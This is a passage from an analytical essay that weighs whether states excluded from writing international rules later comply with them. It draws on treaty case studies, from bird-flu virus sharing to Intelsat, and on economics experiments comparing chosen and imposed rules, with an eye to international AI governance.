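At the end of 2006 Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of H5N1, a bird-flu virus that was killing most of the Indonesians known to have caught it. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given the WHO. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) reports that the WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia objected that poor countries supplied viruses for free and then could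 not afford the vaccines.

Indonesia was not formally excluded. Every WHO member has one vote in the World Health Assembly, the organisation's governing body, and in 2005 and 2006 the Assembly had urged governments to share influenza viruses quickly. Indonesia therefore had an equal say in the rule it refused to follow. But it had little control over what others did with its viruses, and no claim on the vaccines made from them.

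Indonesia's leverage came from the outbreak. Rourke (2020), in *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data*, reports that human infections there rose from 19 in 2005 to 55 in 2006, and that about 80 per cent of the 2006 patients died. In 18 per cent of cases it was unclear whether the patient had been near sick or dead poultry, which raised the fear that the virus had begun to spread between people. If a pandemic was about to start, Indonesia was the most likely place, and vaccine makers would need its viruses.

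The United States said that withholding bird flu samples would violate the revised International Health Regulations, but the regulations did not take effect until June 2007 and do not expressly require countries to share samples. Indonesia relied on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states sovereignty over their genetic resources. Fidler thinks the convention is a poor fit because it is meant to help countries conserve their biological resources, and countries do not want to conserve bird flu.

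In March 2007 the United States and Japan gave $18 million to Indonesia and five other countries for vaccine factories and a stockpile, but this had no effect on the stand-off. The American health secretary accused Indonesia of wanting royalties. An adviser to Indonesia's health minister told the Taipei Times (2008) that Indonesia wanted a system that would make pandemic vaccines accessible to developing countries. The gift's failure to end the dispute slightly supports the adviser's account, although each country's share was small.

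In May 2007 the Assembly passed a resolution that recognised states' sovereign right over their biological resources and asked the WHO's director-general to work out fair ways of sharing benefits. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. WHO responded fully in 2011 with its *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*, which puts virus sharing and access to vaccines "on an equal footing". A company that receives viruses must choose at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10 per cent of its vaccine production or grant royalty-free licences to manufacturers in developing countries, according to IP-Watch's *WHO Members on Verge of New Framework for Pandemic Flu Response* (2011). Companies that use the virus-sharing network also pay an annual contribution.

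By the WHO's count in *15 years of PIP implementation*, companies have paid $350 million and promised about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. No influenza pandemic has yet tested whether they will deliver. The effect on virus sharing is less clear. The National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022) credits the process with rebuilding trust and facilitating sharing. But according to IP-Watch's *WHO Debates Expansion Of Role In Virus-Sharing*, a review group found in 2016 that sharing had risen after the framework's adoption and then declined steadily for two years. A representative of the British laboratory in the network asked whether the decline was real.

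Rourke is more critical. She argues that the framework taught governments to hold back pathogens when other countries need them most, and that nothing in it could prevent a repeat of 2007. Her later examples vary in strength. Saudi Arabia reportedly withheld samples of the MERS coronavirus after a Dutch laboratory applied for a patent on the genetic sequence of a virus isolated from a Saudi patient. This case closely resembles Indonesia's. Brazil did not share Zika samples in early 2016, but more from confusion than protest, because a new biodiversity law had made exporting them a crime until officials worked out how to apply it. Indonesia was also not the first country to withhold samples. In 2006 the WHO's incoming head had to promise to press China for influenza samples, which China soon supplied.

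The same dispute has delayed a wider treaty. The WHO adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left unfinished an annex on exchanging pathogens for vaccines, drugs and tests. All members have a vote, but they disagree about what they will receive. Rich countries bought several times the vaccine they needed during Covid-19, so poorer governments now want guarantees before they share samples or data, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). In November 2026 members reaffirmed their commitment to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

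### China, India and the ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. China and India could join the talks, which the UN's environment programme ran, but they refused to sign a text that mostly suited the industrial countries that had pushed for it. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a promise of help that many of them did not believe.

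Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, asked why China and India later changed their minds. In the late 1980s they used only a small part of the world's CFCs, but they had more than a third of its population, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India four. Projections showed that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the protocol. China and India could wreck the treaty by carrying on as before, whereas Indonesia's leverage came from holding something others wanted.

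China proposed a fund financed entirely by rich countries. A Chinese official admitted that his country would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said that the call for modernisation was "so irresistible" that production would continue. India wanted a binding right to the substitute technology because it feared depending on chemicals that only foreign companies could make. Indian critics spoke of green imperialism.

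In London in June 1990, the members agreed to both demands. They amended the protocol to require the transfer of the best available substitutes and to acknowledge "the developmental needs of developing countries" in its preamble (UNEP, *The London Amendment*, 1990). Donors set the fund at $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. India has since received about $345 million, according to UNEP.

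Pfluger concludes that both countries joined mainly because of these payments, and that trade sanctions also helped. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with outsiders, and Chinese exporters needed access to members' markets. India's government felt the injustice more strongly than China's, and its environment ministry, scientists and small businesses had little enthusiasm for the treaty. Yet India joined only a year after China, while still having doubts. The grievance may explain the extra year, but India's scattered small firms, which the government did not know how to find, may explain it equally well.

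The founders also changed the voting rules, which Pfluger says little about. Under the 1987 text, tightening the controls needed a two-thirds majority whose members accounted for at least half of consumption, so a few industrial countries could block it. The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing and industrial countries, and the two groups hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. Developing countries gained money and decision rights at the same time, so the case can't separate the effects of the two, though China and India had talked mostly about money and technology.

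Every UN member now belongs to the protocol, and compliance has been good, with one striking exception. After 2012, emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 rose again, and scientists traced much of the increase to factories in eastern China. Emissions fell after the scientists published their findings and Chinese authorities inspected the plants. By the time of the lapse, China had received the money and held the votes for two decades. The cause was profit, since CFC-11 was cheaper than its substitutes.

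### The investment and counterfeiting treaties

Adan cites two precedents, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA). These should be the best evidence for her argument, because in both cases a closed group of rich countries wrote rules that it hoped others would adopt.

The 29 members of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies, began negotiating the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) in 1995 to protect foreign investors from discrimination and expropriation. Developing countries disliked the idea and in 1996 resisted an EU attempt to start similar talks at the World Trade Organization. The OECD planned to finish the text first and then get developing countries to accept it, according to India Environment Portal's *MAIght of OECD*. A few non-members, including Argentina, Brazil and Hong Kong, attended as observers.

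The outsiders could not stop the talks on a Multilateral Agreement on Investment. OECD members made about 90 per cent of the world's foreign direct investment, according to the G8 Research Group, and could have signed a treaty among themselves. They failed to because they disagreed. The trade news bulletin SUNS (1998) reported that the United States announced in February 1998 that it would not sign in April as planned. Among other things, the members were quarrelling over the American Helms-Burton Act, which penalised foreign companies for investing in confiscated property in Cuba. Campaigners had meanwhile published a leaked draft and turned it into a public scandal. Ministers suspended the talks in April, according to Jackson (1999), *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, a report for the US Congress. France, which also wanted to protect its film industry, pulled out in October.

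Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, likewise finds that the members disagreed on many points and that civil-society opposition mattered. He adds that the critics misunderstood what the treaty would have done. Global Policy Forum, which sided with the campaigners, also credits pressure from the governments of poor countries. Those governments did object, but neither their objections nor the threat that they would stay out explains why the United States and France abandoned the treaty.

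Exclusion had one indirect effect on the OECD's investment talks. When Lionel Jospin, the French prime minister, announced France's withdrawal, he said that the subject belonged at the WTO (Raghavan, 1998, *OECD MAI talks "clinically dead"?*). The narrow membership at least gave France a respectable reason to leave. At the WTO, where every member can block a decision, developing countries refused to negotiate on investment at the Cancún conference of 2003, and members dropped the subject from the trade round the following year. As supporters of small groups would expect, developing countries could stop the investment rules only once they were included in the talks.

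Eleven parties, including the United States, the EU, Japan, Mexico and Morocco, negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) between 2008 and 2010 to strengthen enforcement against counterfeits and pirated copies. They left out China, where most counterfeits came from, as well as India and Brazil. India and China attacked the treaty at the WTO in 2010. India had a particular reason to worry because Dutch customs officers had been seizing Indian generic medicines on their way to other developing countries.

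Like the MAI, this treaty failed because of domestic opposition, not because of those complaints. In early 2012 tens of thousands of people demonstrated across Europe, first and most heavily in Poland, because they feared that the treaty would lead to internet surveillance. Several governments then suspended ratification, and in July the European Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39. It needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ever ratified it. The demonstrators resented being excluded from secret negotiations, as the MAI's critics had, but they were citizens of the negotiating states. In both cases, legislators and voters inside the group felt bypassed. This mechanism differs from the one Adan describes, and it would remain even if Brazil had joined the negotiations.

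### The tax deal

From 2013, the OECD and G20 countries wrote a package of measures to curb multinational companies' shifting of profits to places with low taxes. Most developing countries had little part in the drafting. In 2016 the OECD opened the work to outsiders through the Inclusive Framework, a forum in which any country could take part on an equal footing if it accepted four minimum standards from the package and paid a fee. Newcomers gained the right to help decide future rules, but they had to follow existing standards they hadn't written.

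The forum went on to negotiate a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinationals, and 136 of its 140 members agreed to it in October 2021. Inclusion may not fully explain this support, because the tax was also designed to make refusal pointless. If a company pays less than 15 per cent on its profits in one country, other countries where it operates may collect the difference, so a tax haven that stays out loses the revenue to them and gains nothing. This fits Lloyd Gruber's argument that states may join an arrangement they dislike because staying out would leave them worse off.

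Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not agree to the tax deal. Kenya and Nigeria thought it would bring them little revenue and limit how they could tax technology companies. Both have since adopted much of the deal anyway by passing minimum taxes of 15 per cent on large multinationals.

They did not drop the grievance, though. African governments, led by Nigeria, argued that the OECD still set the agenda and that small delegations could not keep up with its meetings. In 2022 they persuaded the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote, to open talks on international tax. In November 2023 a committee of the Assembly voted 125 to 48 to begin work on a UN tax convention, with the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States against. Most countries that voted for it already belonged to the OECD's forum.

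Of the six cases, tax most clearly shows complaints about procedure leading to a rival set of rules. It supports Adan's view that early drafts lock in features that joining later doesn't change. The rivalry is orderly, however, and the governments behind it also expect a UN convention to bring them more revenue.

The United States, which has the most influence over the tax deal, has also posed the greatest threat to it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. That June the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions, and in January 2026 the wider forum accepted the exemption. Kenya took part in the forum on an equal footing but did not get a comparable concession.

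### The blacklist

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, writes the world's standards against money laundering and, since 2001, the financing of terrorism. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its recommendations. Most of the others belong to affiliated regional bodies, which can send delegations to its meetings but don't take part in its decisions.

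In June 2000 the task force published a list of fifteen "non-cooperative" places, including the Bahamas, Israel, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. None was a member. Several small states protested that a club of rich countries had no right to judge them. They had no leverage, because international banks began to treat customers from the listed places with suspicion, and a small financial centre can't operate without foreign banks. The listed governments rewrote their laws. The task force listed 23 jurisdictions in all and had removed every one by October 2006. Russia gained a vote by complying, leaving the list in 2002 and becoming a member in 2003.

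Governments' objections to the coercion had some effect at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where listed countries do have votes. The two institutions agreed to work with the task force on assessments only if it held off from another round of blacklisting. The task force brought listing back a few years later in a revised form, with a "grey list" for countries that have promised to improve and a blacklist for the worst.

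The evidence that listing changes behaviour is fairly good. Julia Morse, in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), finds that listed countries are quicker to make financing terrorism a crime, and that the pressure comes mainly through banks and investors. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 IMF working paper, estimate that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. That seems very large, and listed countries often have other troubles that frighten investors, so the estimate is more useful for explaining why governments worry about listing than for measuring its exact effect. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and complained that India had politicised the process, but still completed all 34 actions the task force asked for.

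*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) tested whether compliance was real or only on paper. The researchers posed as customers who wanted anonymity and sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies. The task force's rules require such firms to check who the real owner is. Firms in tax havens did so more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. Here, outsiders whom the task force had pressed for years followed the rule better than the states that wrote it, because nobody could credibly threaten to cut off American banks.

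North Korea and Iran, which have been on the blacklist longest, barely respond to it, as one would expect from Miller's argument about nuclear sanctions. Both were already under heavy sanctions, so being listed could do them little further harm.

### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and had the money to build a global system by itself, but it chose to build one with other countries. It wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in the developing world, and it did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells this history in detail and offers Intelsat as a model for a joint project on artificial general intelligence.

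A law authorised the American satellite project in August 1962, and within a month American officials had decided to keep the UN and the developing countries out of the negotiations. They expected the Soviet Union to use UN talks for delay, and developing countries to demand one vote each. The Europeans, who had cable and radio networks to protect, were the main opponents. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that their technology was not good enough, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

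The interim agreements took two years. Members voted in proportion to their expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the vote, according to Forethought. New members could never hold more than 17 per cent between them, which Forethought says kept the American share above 50.5 per cent. But a 17 per cent dilution would reduce 60.1 to 49.9, so the 61 per cent that other histories give is probably right.

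America's partners nevertheless had some power. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed 12.5 per cent of the vote beyond its own share. Canada, Japan and Australia together held only 8.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. Forethought reports that members took most decisions unanimously. The Europeans' main gain was a promise to renegotiate everything within a few years, by which time they expected to be stronger.

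Developing countries had no part in writing these terms, but they joined Intelsat in large numbers. They had a little leverage, because the United States needed permission to build ground stations and needed radio frequencies allocated by an international conference where each country had one vote. They didn't use this leverage because Intelsat offered them links they could get nowhere else.

The Soviet Union proposed Intersputnik, a rival to Intelsat, in 1968 and launched it in 1971. It remained tiny because Soviet satellites were less advanced and the country, whose long-distance traffic was mostly domestic, had little use for an international network. The Soviet Union was motivated by superpower rivalry, which a seat at Intelsat would not have removed.

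The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes and gave each country one vote in an assembly. The American company that had managed the system lost that role by 1979. The Americans had expected to make these concessions and had tried to delay them as long as possible. The interim terms had ruled out separate regional systems, but members could now set them up after consulting Intelsat.

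In 1974 an American rocket launched Symphonie, a French and German satellite, but Washington had insisted that its owners not use it commercially to compete with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation the United States had founded. This strengthened the French case for an independent European rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979. Eutelsat, a European satellite network, began operating in the early 1980s. By then Intelsat limited the American share of votes to 40 per cent and the Europeans had a good deal of influence in it, but they still built their own rocket and satellite network. In 1984 the United States also allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat.

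### Leverage, votes and grievance

| Case | Whom the founders left out, and from what | Outsiders' leverage | What outsiders did | What the founders changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-flu samples | Indonesia, from vaccines and control of its samples | High: viruses that vaccine makers needed | Withheld samples | Benefits | Sharing rose, then dipped |
| Ozone | China and India, from terms they could afford | High: future CFC production | Stayed out | Money, technology, some votes | Universal membership |
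| MAI | Developing countries, from the talks | Low | Protested | Nothing | Members abandoned it |
| ACTA | China, India, Brazil and others, from the talks | Low to moderate | Protested at the WTO | Nothing | European Parliament rejected it |
| Minimum tax | Most developing countries, from the first package | Low | Mostly joined, then turned to the UN | Votes, backed by pressure | Wide adoption, a rival process, a US exemption |
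| Financial Action Task Force | About 160 jurisdictions, from decisions | Very low | Complained and complied | Little: pressure instead | Formal compliance, except by isolated states |
| Intelsat | Developing countries and the Soviet Union, from the talks | Low at first | Joined; Soviet rival | Votes, from 1973 | Near-monopoly until the 1980s |

Having a vote on the rules poorly predicts whether a country followed them. Indonesia refused the WHO's rules despite having a full vote there, while the Bahamas obeyed the task force's rules without having a vote on them. Grievance is no better a predictor, because outsiders complained in nearly every case, and the Indian government, among the most indignant, signed the ozone treaty when the terms improved. The two treaties that failed outright do not help settle the question, because their own members killed them before any outsider had to choose.

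The best predictor of how outsiders reacted is which side could do more harm by withholding what the other needed. Indonesia had virus samples, and China and India could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. All three held back, and the founders paid. Small financial centres needed foreign banks, low-tax countries could not stop others from taxing their companies, and developing countries needed satellite links. These outsiders went along with rules that some of them thought illegitimate. The exceptions needed the founders less, because Iran and North Korea were already cut off and the Soviet Union had its own satellites.

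In hindsight, one can find leverage in any state that got its way, so changes within a case are better evidence than differences between cases. Indonesia had accepted the same virus-sharing system for decades and stopped only when the outbreak made its viruses valuable. The Europeans accepted an American majority at Intelsat in 1964, when they had no rockets, and built competitors once they could.

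Votes still mattered in two ways. The founders of the ozone fund granted them as part of the deal, and perhaps China and India would have trusted the fund less without seats on the committee that spent its money. In the tax case, governments that had joined late, on terms set by others, used their existing votes at the UN to start a second negotiation. But a vote alone did not bring in a holdout state in any of the six cases, and the states that joined for benefits asked for practical ones, such as vaccines or substitute chemicals.

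Leverage also explains whether a state signs better than it explains how well the state complies. Nobody has measured how willingly the listed governments share intelligence with the task force's members, or how carefully African tax offices apply the OECD's standards. Those states could be withholding help, and the record of laws passed and agreements signed would look the same. The Intelsat case shows how long an outsider's weakness can last. About sixteen years passed between the Europeans' decision that they couldn't build a rival and the first flight of Ariane, and for most of that time the Americans could have mistaken Europe's lack of rockets for consent.

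## Experiments on whether a say in the rules raises compliance

Laboratory experiments can measure people's willingness to obey a rule more directly than treaty records can. Researchers can let one group choose a rule, impose the same rule and penalty on another group, and count how many people in each group obey. Because both groups face the same benefits and sanctions, any difference in behaviour should come from L, the term in the earlier inequality for what people will sacrifice because they regard a rule as legitimate.

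### The two games

Most of these experiments use one of two games. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman's *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other player 10. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 40 each instead of 50.

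A public goods game poses the same problem to a group. Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010), in *Choosing the Carrot or the Stick?*, gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens per round. Every token a player put into a common pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If all four gave everything, each would end the round with 32 tokens, but a player who kept everything while the other three gave everything would end with 44.

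### The same fine, chosen or imposed

Dal Bó and colleagues recruited 276 students at Brown University and divided them into groups of four. Members played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs, then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut a defector's payoff from 60 points to 48, just below the 50 each player earned when both cooperated. Cooperation was still risky, because it gave the higher expected payoff only to a player who was at least 94 per cent sure that the partner would cooperate too.

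People who vote for a fine may be more cooperative to begin with, so comparing groups that chose it with groups that did not would run into the selection bias that troubles studies of the NPT. To avoid this, the computer decided at random whether to count each group's votes. If it ignored them, it also decided at random whether to introduce the fine. The players learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had decided the matter, but not how many had voted each way. Because Dal Bó and colleagues knew how everyone had voted, they could compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine. These are the shares who cooperated in the first round under the fine:

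| | The group chose the fine | The computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Players who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

Cooperation was about 55 percentage points higher in groups that chose the fine than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 4 of these points to differences between the people in the two sets of groups, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it. Having a say thus increased the effect of the fine by about 40 per cent.

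Players also learn from a successful vote that others in their group want cooperation, which could explain the result without legitimacy. In further sessions with 148 students, the computer told some players that at least two members of their group had voted for the fine, then imposed the fine itself. Among supporters of the fine, 62.5 per cent cooperated, well short of 82 per cent. By this comparison, the information about votes accounts for about a fifth of the effect.

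The result weakens when the data are divided more finely. In groups that had split two against two, cooperation over the next ten rounds was 52 per cent where the vote had decided and 44 per cent where the computer had, a gap that could be due to chance. Among the fine's supporters, the whole effect came from the half who scored lower on a standard maths test. In that half, 86 per cent cooperated under a chosen fine and 38 per cent under an imposed one, compared with 77 and 76 per cent in the other half. These subgroups had only 16 to 29 people each, so the pattern may be due to chance. If it is real, the effect might be weaker among trained negotiators.

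Players who had voted against the fine at first cooperated no more when their group had outvoted them than when a computer had overruled everyone. In several later rounds they cooperated more where the group had chosen the fine, partly because they kept meeting its supporters. A government that loses a vote in an international assembly is in a similar position, so a vote may do little to make the states that most dislike a rule comply with it.

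Of the 38 groups whose votes counted, 20 ended up without the fine. If these groups are included, cooperation in the next round was 43 per cent where players decided and 50 per cent where the computer imposed the fine. Over all ten rounds, it was 37 per cent where players decided and 33 per cent under the imposed fine. Only 16 groups had the fine imposed on them, so neither gap is very reliable. Voting made the fine work better but also made it less likely that a group would have one, so both sides of the dispute about small groups could cite these results.

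### Rewards, punishments and elected monitors

Sutter and colleagues asked whether people contribute more when they choose how to enforce cooperation. Their 2008 working paper describes an experiment with 440 students in Innsbruck. Some groups could spend tokens to reward or punish individual members after each round. Spending one token changed the other player's earnings by either one token or three, depending on the group. In some groups the experimenters decided which tool the members had, while others could choose rewards, punishments or neither. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens:

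| Tool | Experimenters imposed it | Group chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 token | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Punishment of 1 token | 8.8 | 16.1 |
| Reward of 3 tokens | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Punishment of 3 tokens | 12.1 | No group chose it |

The most striking figure, 16.1, comes from only five groups, and one of those got the punishment tool by lot because none of its members had voted. The differences for rewards fall just short of conventional statistical significance. Sutter and colleagues did not use a random override, so groups that chose punishment may have contained unusually cooperative people. Still, groups that chose mild punishment contributed more than groups on which the experimenters imposed punishment three times as severe. If governments behaved similarly, letting them help design enforcement could partly replace harsher sanctions.

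Given the choice, though, no group chose severe punishment, and 17 of 20 chose the large reward. Supporters of small groups worry that newcomers would vote for weaker sanctions. These students did, but they still contributed at least as much as groups that had severe punishment imposed on them. Those who paid a small fee to vote had to agree unanimously. Of the 57 groups in which anyone voted, 46 agreed within four ballots, but one needed 103, which took less than ten minutes in the laboratory.

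Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, tested this question in Uganda by having some groups of players elect the person who would enforce cooperation. Grossman (2011) gives the details in his dissertation, *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*. More than 1,500 farmers from 50 cooperatives played in sessions of about ten. In each round, a farmer received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and privately decided how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and shared out equally. After two rounds, some sessions gained a monitor, who could spend one coin to take three from any player who had contributed too little. Some of these sessions chose the monitor by lottery and others by secret ballot.

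Contributions were 15 per cent higher under a monitor picked by lottery, and 25 per cent higher under an elected one, than in sessions with no monitor. Contributions under elected monitors were therefore 9 per cent higher than under monitors picked by lottery. Most of that gap appeared in the first monitored round, before players had seen anyone punished. After being punished, players raised their next contribution by almost one coin if the monitor was elected, and by a little over half a coin if the monitor was picked by lottery.

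The farmers tended to elect men who were richer and better educated than average, but Grossman found that these traits did not predict how much others contributed. When he compared elected monitors with others who faced similar contributions, he found only weak evidence that the elected ones were stricter. He can't rule out that voters saw qualities his team missed. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), a commentary on the experiment, concluded that people want a say in who has the power to punish. That conclusion is fair, but three-fifths of the gain came from having any monitor at all. For an AI agreement, the closest parallel would be letting all the inspected states elect the head of the inspection agency, a smaller concession than giving them a vote on the rules.

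Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, found that farmers who deferred more to authority in the game also cooperated more in their own associations, where they faced a similar dilemma.

*Endogenous Institutions a network experiment* (2023) reports a gain of about the same size from electing a monitor. Contributions were 8.6 per cent higher when loosely connected groups elected a well-connected member than when the experimenters made the choice. The gain was 22 per cent when loosely connected groups voted to have no monitor, so choosing seems to matter even when the group chooses less enforcement.

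Players will also accept concentrated power if they hand it over themselves. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players give one another their power to punish. Groups whose members all kept that power failed to stop free-riding. When transfers were possible, cooperators who disliked punishing gave their power to others who would use it for the group, and cooperation lasted. So concentrated enforcement need not provoke resentment, though in this experiment the enforcers got their power from the people they policed.

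### Where the effect disappears

The clearest contrary result comes from China. In *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017) had Chinese students and workers play a public goods game and found that they cooperated most when the experimenters imposed the rule. The difference came from participants who placed more value on accepting authority, and Vollan and colleagues conclude that an institution works best when it fits people's values and norms. The experiment shows that voting is only one possible source of legitimacy. China's government might still reject rules imposed by a foreign coalition, since deferring to authority at home is different from deferring to a rival abroad.

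Attempts to reproduce the effect elsewhere have had mixed results. Kingsley and Brown (2016) found no gain from letting players choose the institution in a public goods game. Carlo Gallier, in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games* (2020), tested a rule that told players to contribute everything, backed by a penalty too small to deter free-riders. Contributions rose when groups voted for the rule, but voting had no effect of its own once he controlled for the kind of people who voted for it and for what the result told players about each other. Dal Bó and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the effect remained after the same two corrections.

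Dal Bó and Foster, with Kenju Kamei, returned to the problem in *The Democracy Effect*. They confirmed the effect in the 2010 data with a new statistical method, but found none in a new experiment in which participants did a task for pay and nobody's earnings depended on how hard the others worked. A vote may therefore help mainly by persuading players that others will cooperate. If so, it should matter more for an agreement to pause AI development together, where each state's willingness depends on the others, than for a rule that would be equally burdensome to a state whatever the others did.

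Most governments bound by a treaty inherited it from the predecessors who negotiated it. Pascal Langenbach and Franziska Tausch studied a similar situation in *Inherited Institutions* (2019), in which a second set of players took over a rule from the first. Players who inherited a rule their predecessors had voted for cooperated no more than those who inherited an imposed one. Players whose predecessors had voted the rule down cooperated less. This is discouraging for Adan's idea of early inclusion as diplomatic capital, at least if a government expects the capital to outlast the officials who took part.

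### Negotiators and citizens

Most of these players were students or farmers. For *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues recruited 102 people from policy and business who averaged 21 years of experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A selfish player would therefore accept any positive amount.

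People often reject low offers, and these experienced negotiators did so more often than students or the general public. The more experienced among them demanded even more. This is a problem for Lloyd Gruber's theory, in which a government accepts membership worth 6 because exclusion is worth only 4. It also supports Knopf's suggestion that unequal treatment could lead states to act against their own interests. However, the refusals may come more from bargaining habit than from a sense of injustice, if a negotiator has learned over 21 years that refusing a poor offer brings a better one next time.

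The game also differs from exclusion in two ways. A player who rejects an offer objects to a small share, whereas an excluded state may object to having no part in the decision. The player can also veto the deal and leave the proposer with nothing. An excluded state usually can't do this, although Indonesia came close when it withheld its virus samples.

Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg tested more directly what makes people consider an international body legitimate in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019). In a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world, they varied what respondents read about the procedures and results of organisations that deal with the economy, security and climate change. Procedures and results both affected how legitimate people thought an organisation was. Respondents cared whether it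 was democratic and fair, and also whether it was competent.

A coalition that kept AI safe and shared the gains might therefore earn some legitimacy without giving outsiders a vote, and one that failed could lose legitimacy despite excellent procedures. But the experiment measured opinions, not compliance, and it surveyed citizens rather than officials who enforce rules, such as those running customs services. With Soetkin Verhaegen, the same researchers later found that elites in five countries regarded international organisations as more legitimate than the general public did. Officials deciding whether to help enforce a rule may therefore need less convincing than their country's voters.

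### From a group of four to 193 governments

The sums in these games were small. The Brown students earned about $25 each for half an hour, and a player who cooperated with a defector lost 60 cents compared with defecting too. The Ugandan farmers played for much more relative to their incomes and still contributed more under elected monitors. Even so, half a day's wage is far less than a government would give up by abandoning a programme it thought its survival depended on. The experiments are a better guide to withheld help, where the stakes are also small. Players also couldn't leave the group and build a rival one, so the experiments can't show whether a vote would stop a state from doing so.

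Among the fine's supporters at Brown, the effect of having chosen it lasted through all ten rounds, and elected monitors in Uganda still had an 8 per cent advantage after four. But the student sessions averaged less than an hour, while a treaty lasts for decades, during which members see who cheats. As Kaplow found for nuclear rules, compliance depends partly on how well others have complied, which could matter more than how the rules were chosen.

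Governments also answer to people at home. Milinski and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, ran a game modelled on climate negotiations, in which players had to raise a target sum over ten rounds. In one version, representatives played for small groups, which could re-elect them or vote them out. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who contributed little and held firm until fairer ones made up most of the shortfall. A say in the rules may therefore give voters a reason to choose a hard bargainer, even if their government thinks the process is fair.

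One vote also counts for much less in a large assembly. Suppose everyone else votes by tossing a coin. In a group of four that breaks ties by lot, as in the Brown experiment, one player's vote changes the chance that the fine passes by 37.5 percentage points. Among the UN's 193 members, deciding by simple majority, one vote would decide the result about 6 per cent of the time, and real votes are seldom so close. The General Assembly's vote to begin work on a tax convention, 125 to 48, would still have passed if any one supporter had not voted for it. Dal Bó and colleagues said it was unclear how far their result applied to democracy in a state or nation, and they hoped to test the effect of group size.

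The effect should nearly vanish in such an assembly if people comply because they had influence, but it might survive if they comply because someone asked them. Sutter and colleagues found that contributions did not depend on how many members of a group had voted, which slightly favours the second explanation. A consensus rule would restore each state's influence, but only by giving every state a veto.

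In the experiments that compared chosen with imposed rules or monitors, everyone in a group had the same rights. Either everyone's vote counted, or nobody's did and a computer, a lottery or the experimenters decided. An excluded state, by contrast, has no vote on rules that other states vote on. Jaswant Singh's complaint about nuclear apartheid was about that inequality. Being overruled by a random number generator is probably less insulting than being overruled by a rival, so the experiments probably understate the resentment that exclusion causes. But a small state might trust a few experienced governments to write technical rules, whereas a group of students has no reason to think that a computer knows better. In that case, the experiments would overstate the resentment.

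## What states left out of AI decisions have done so far

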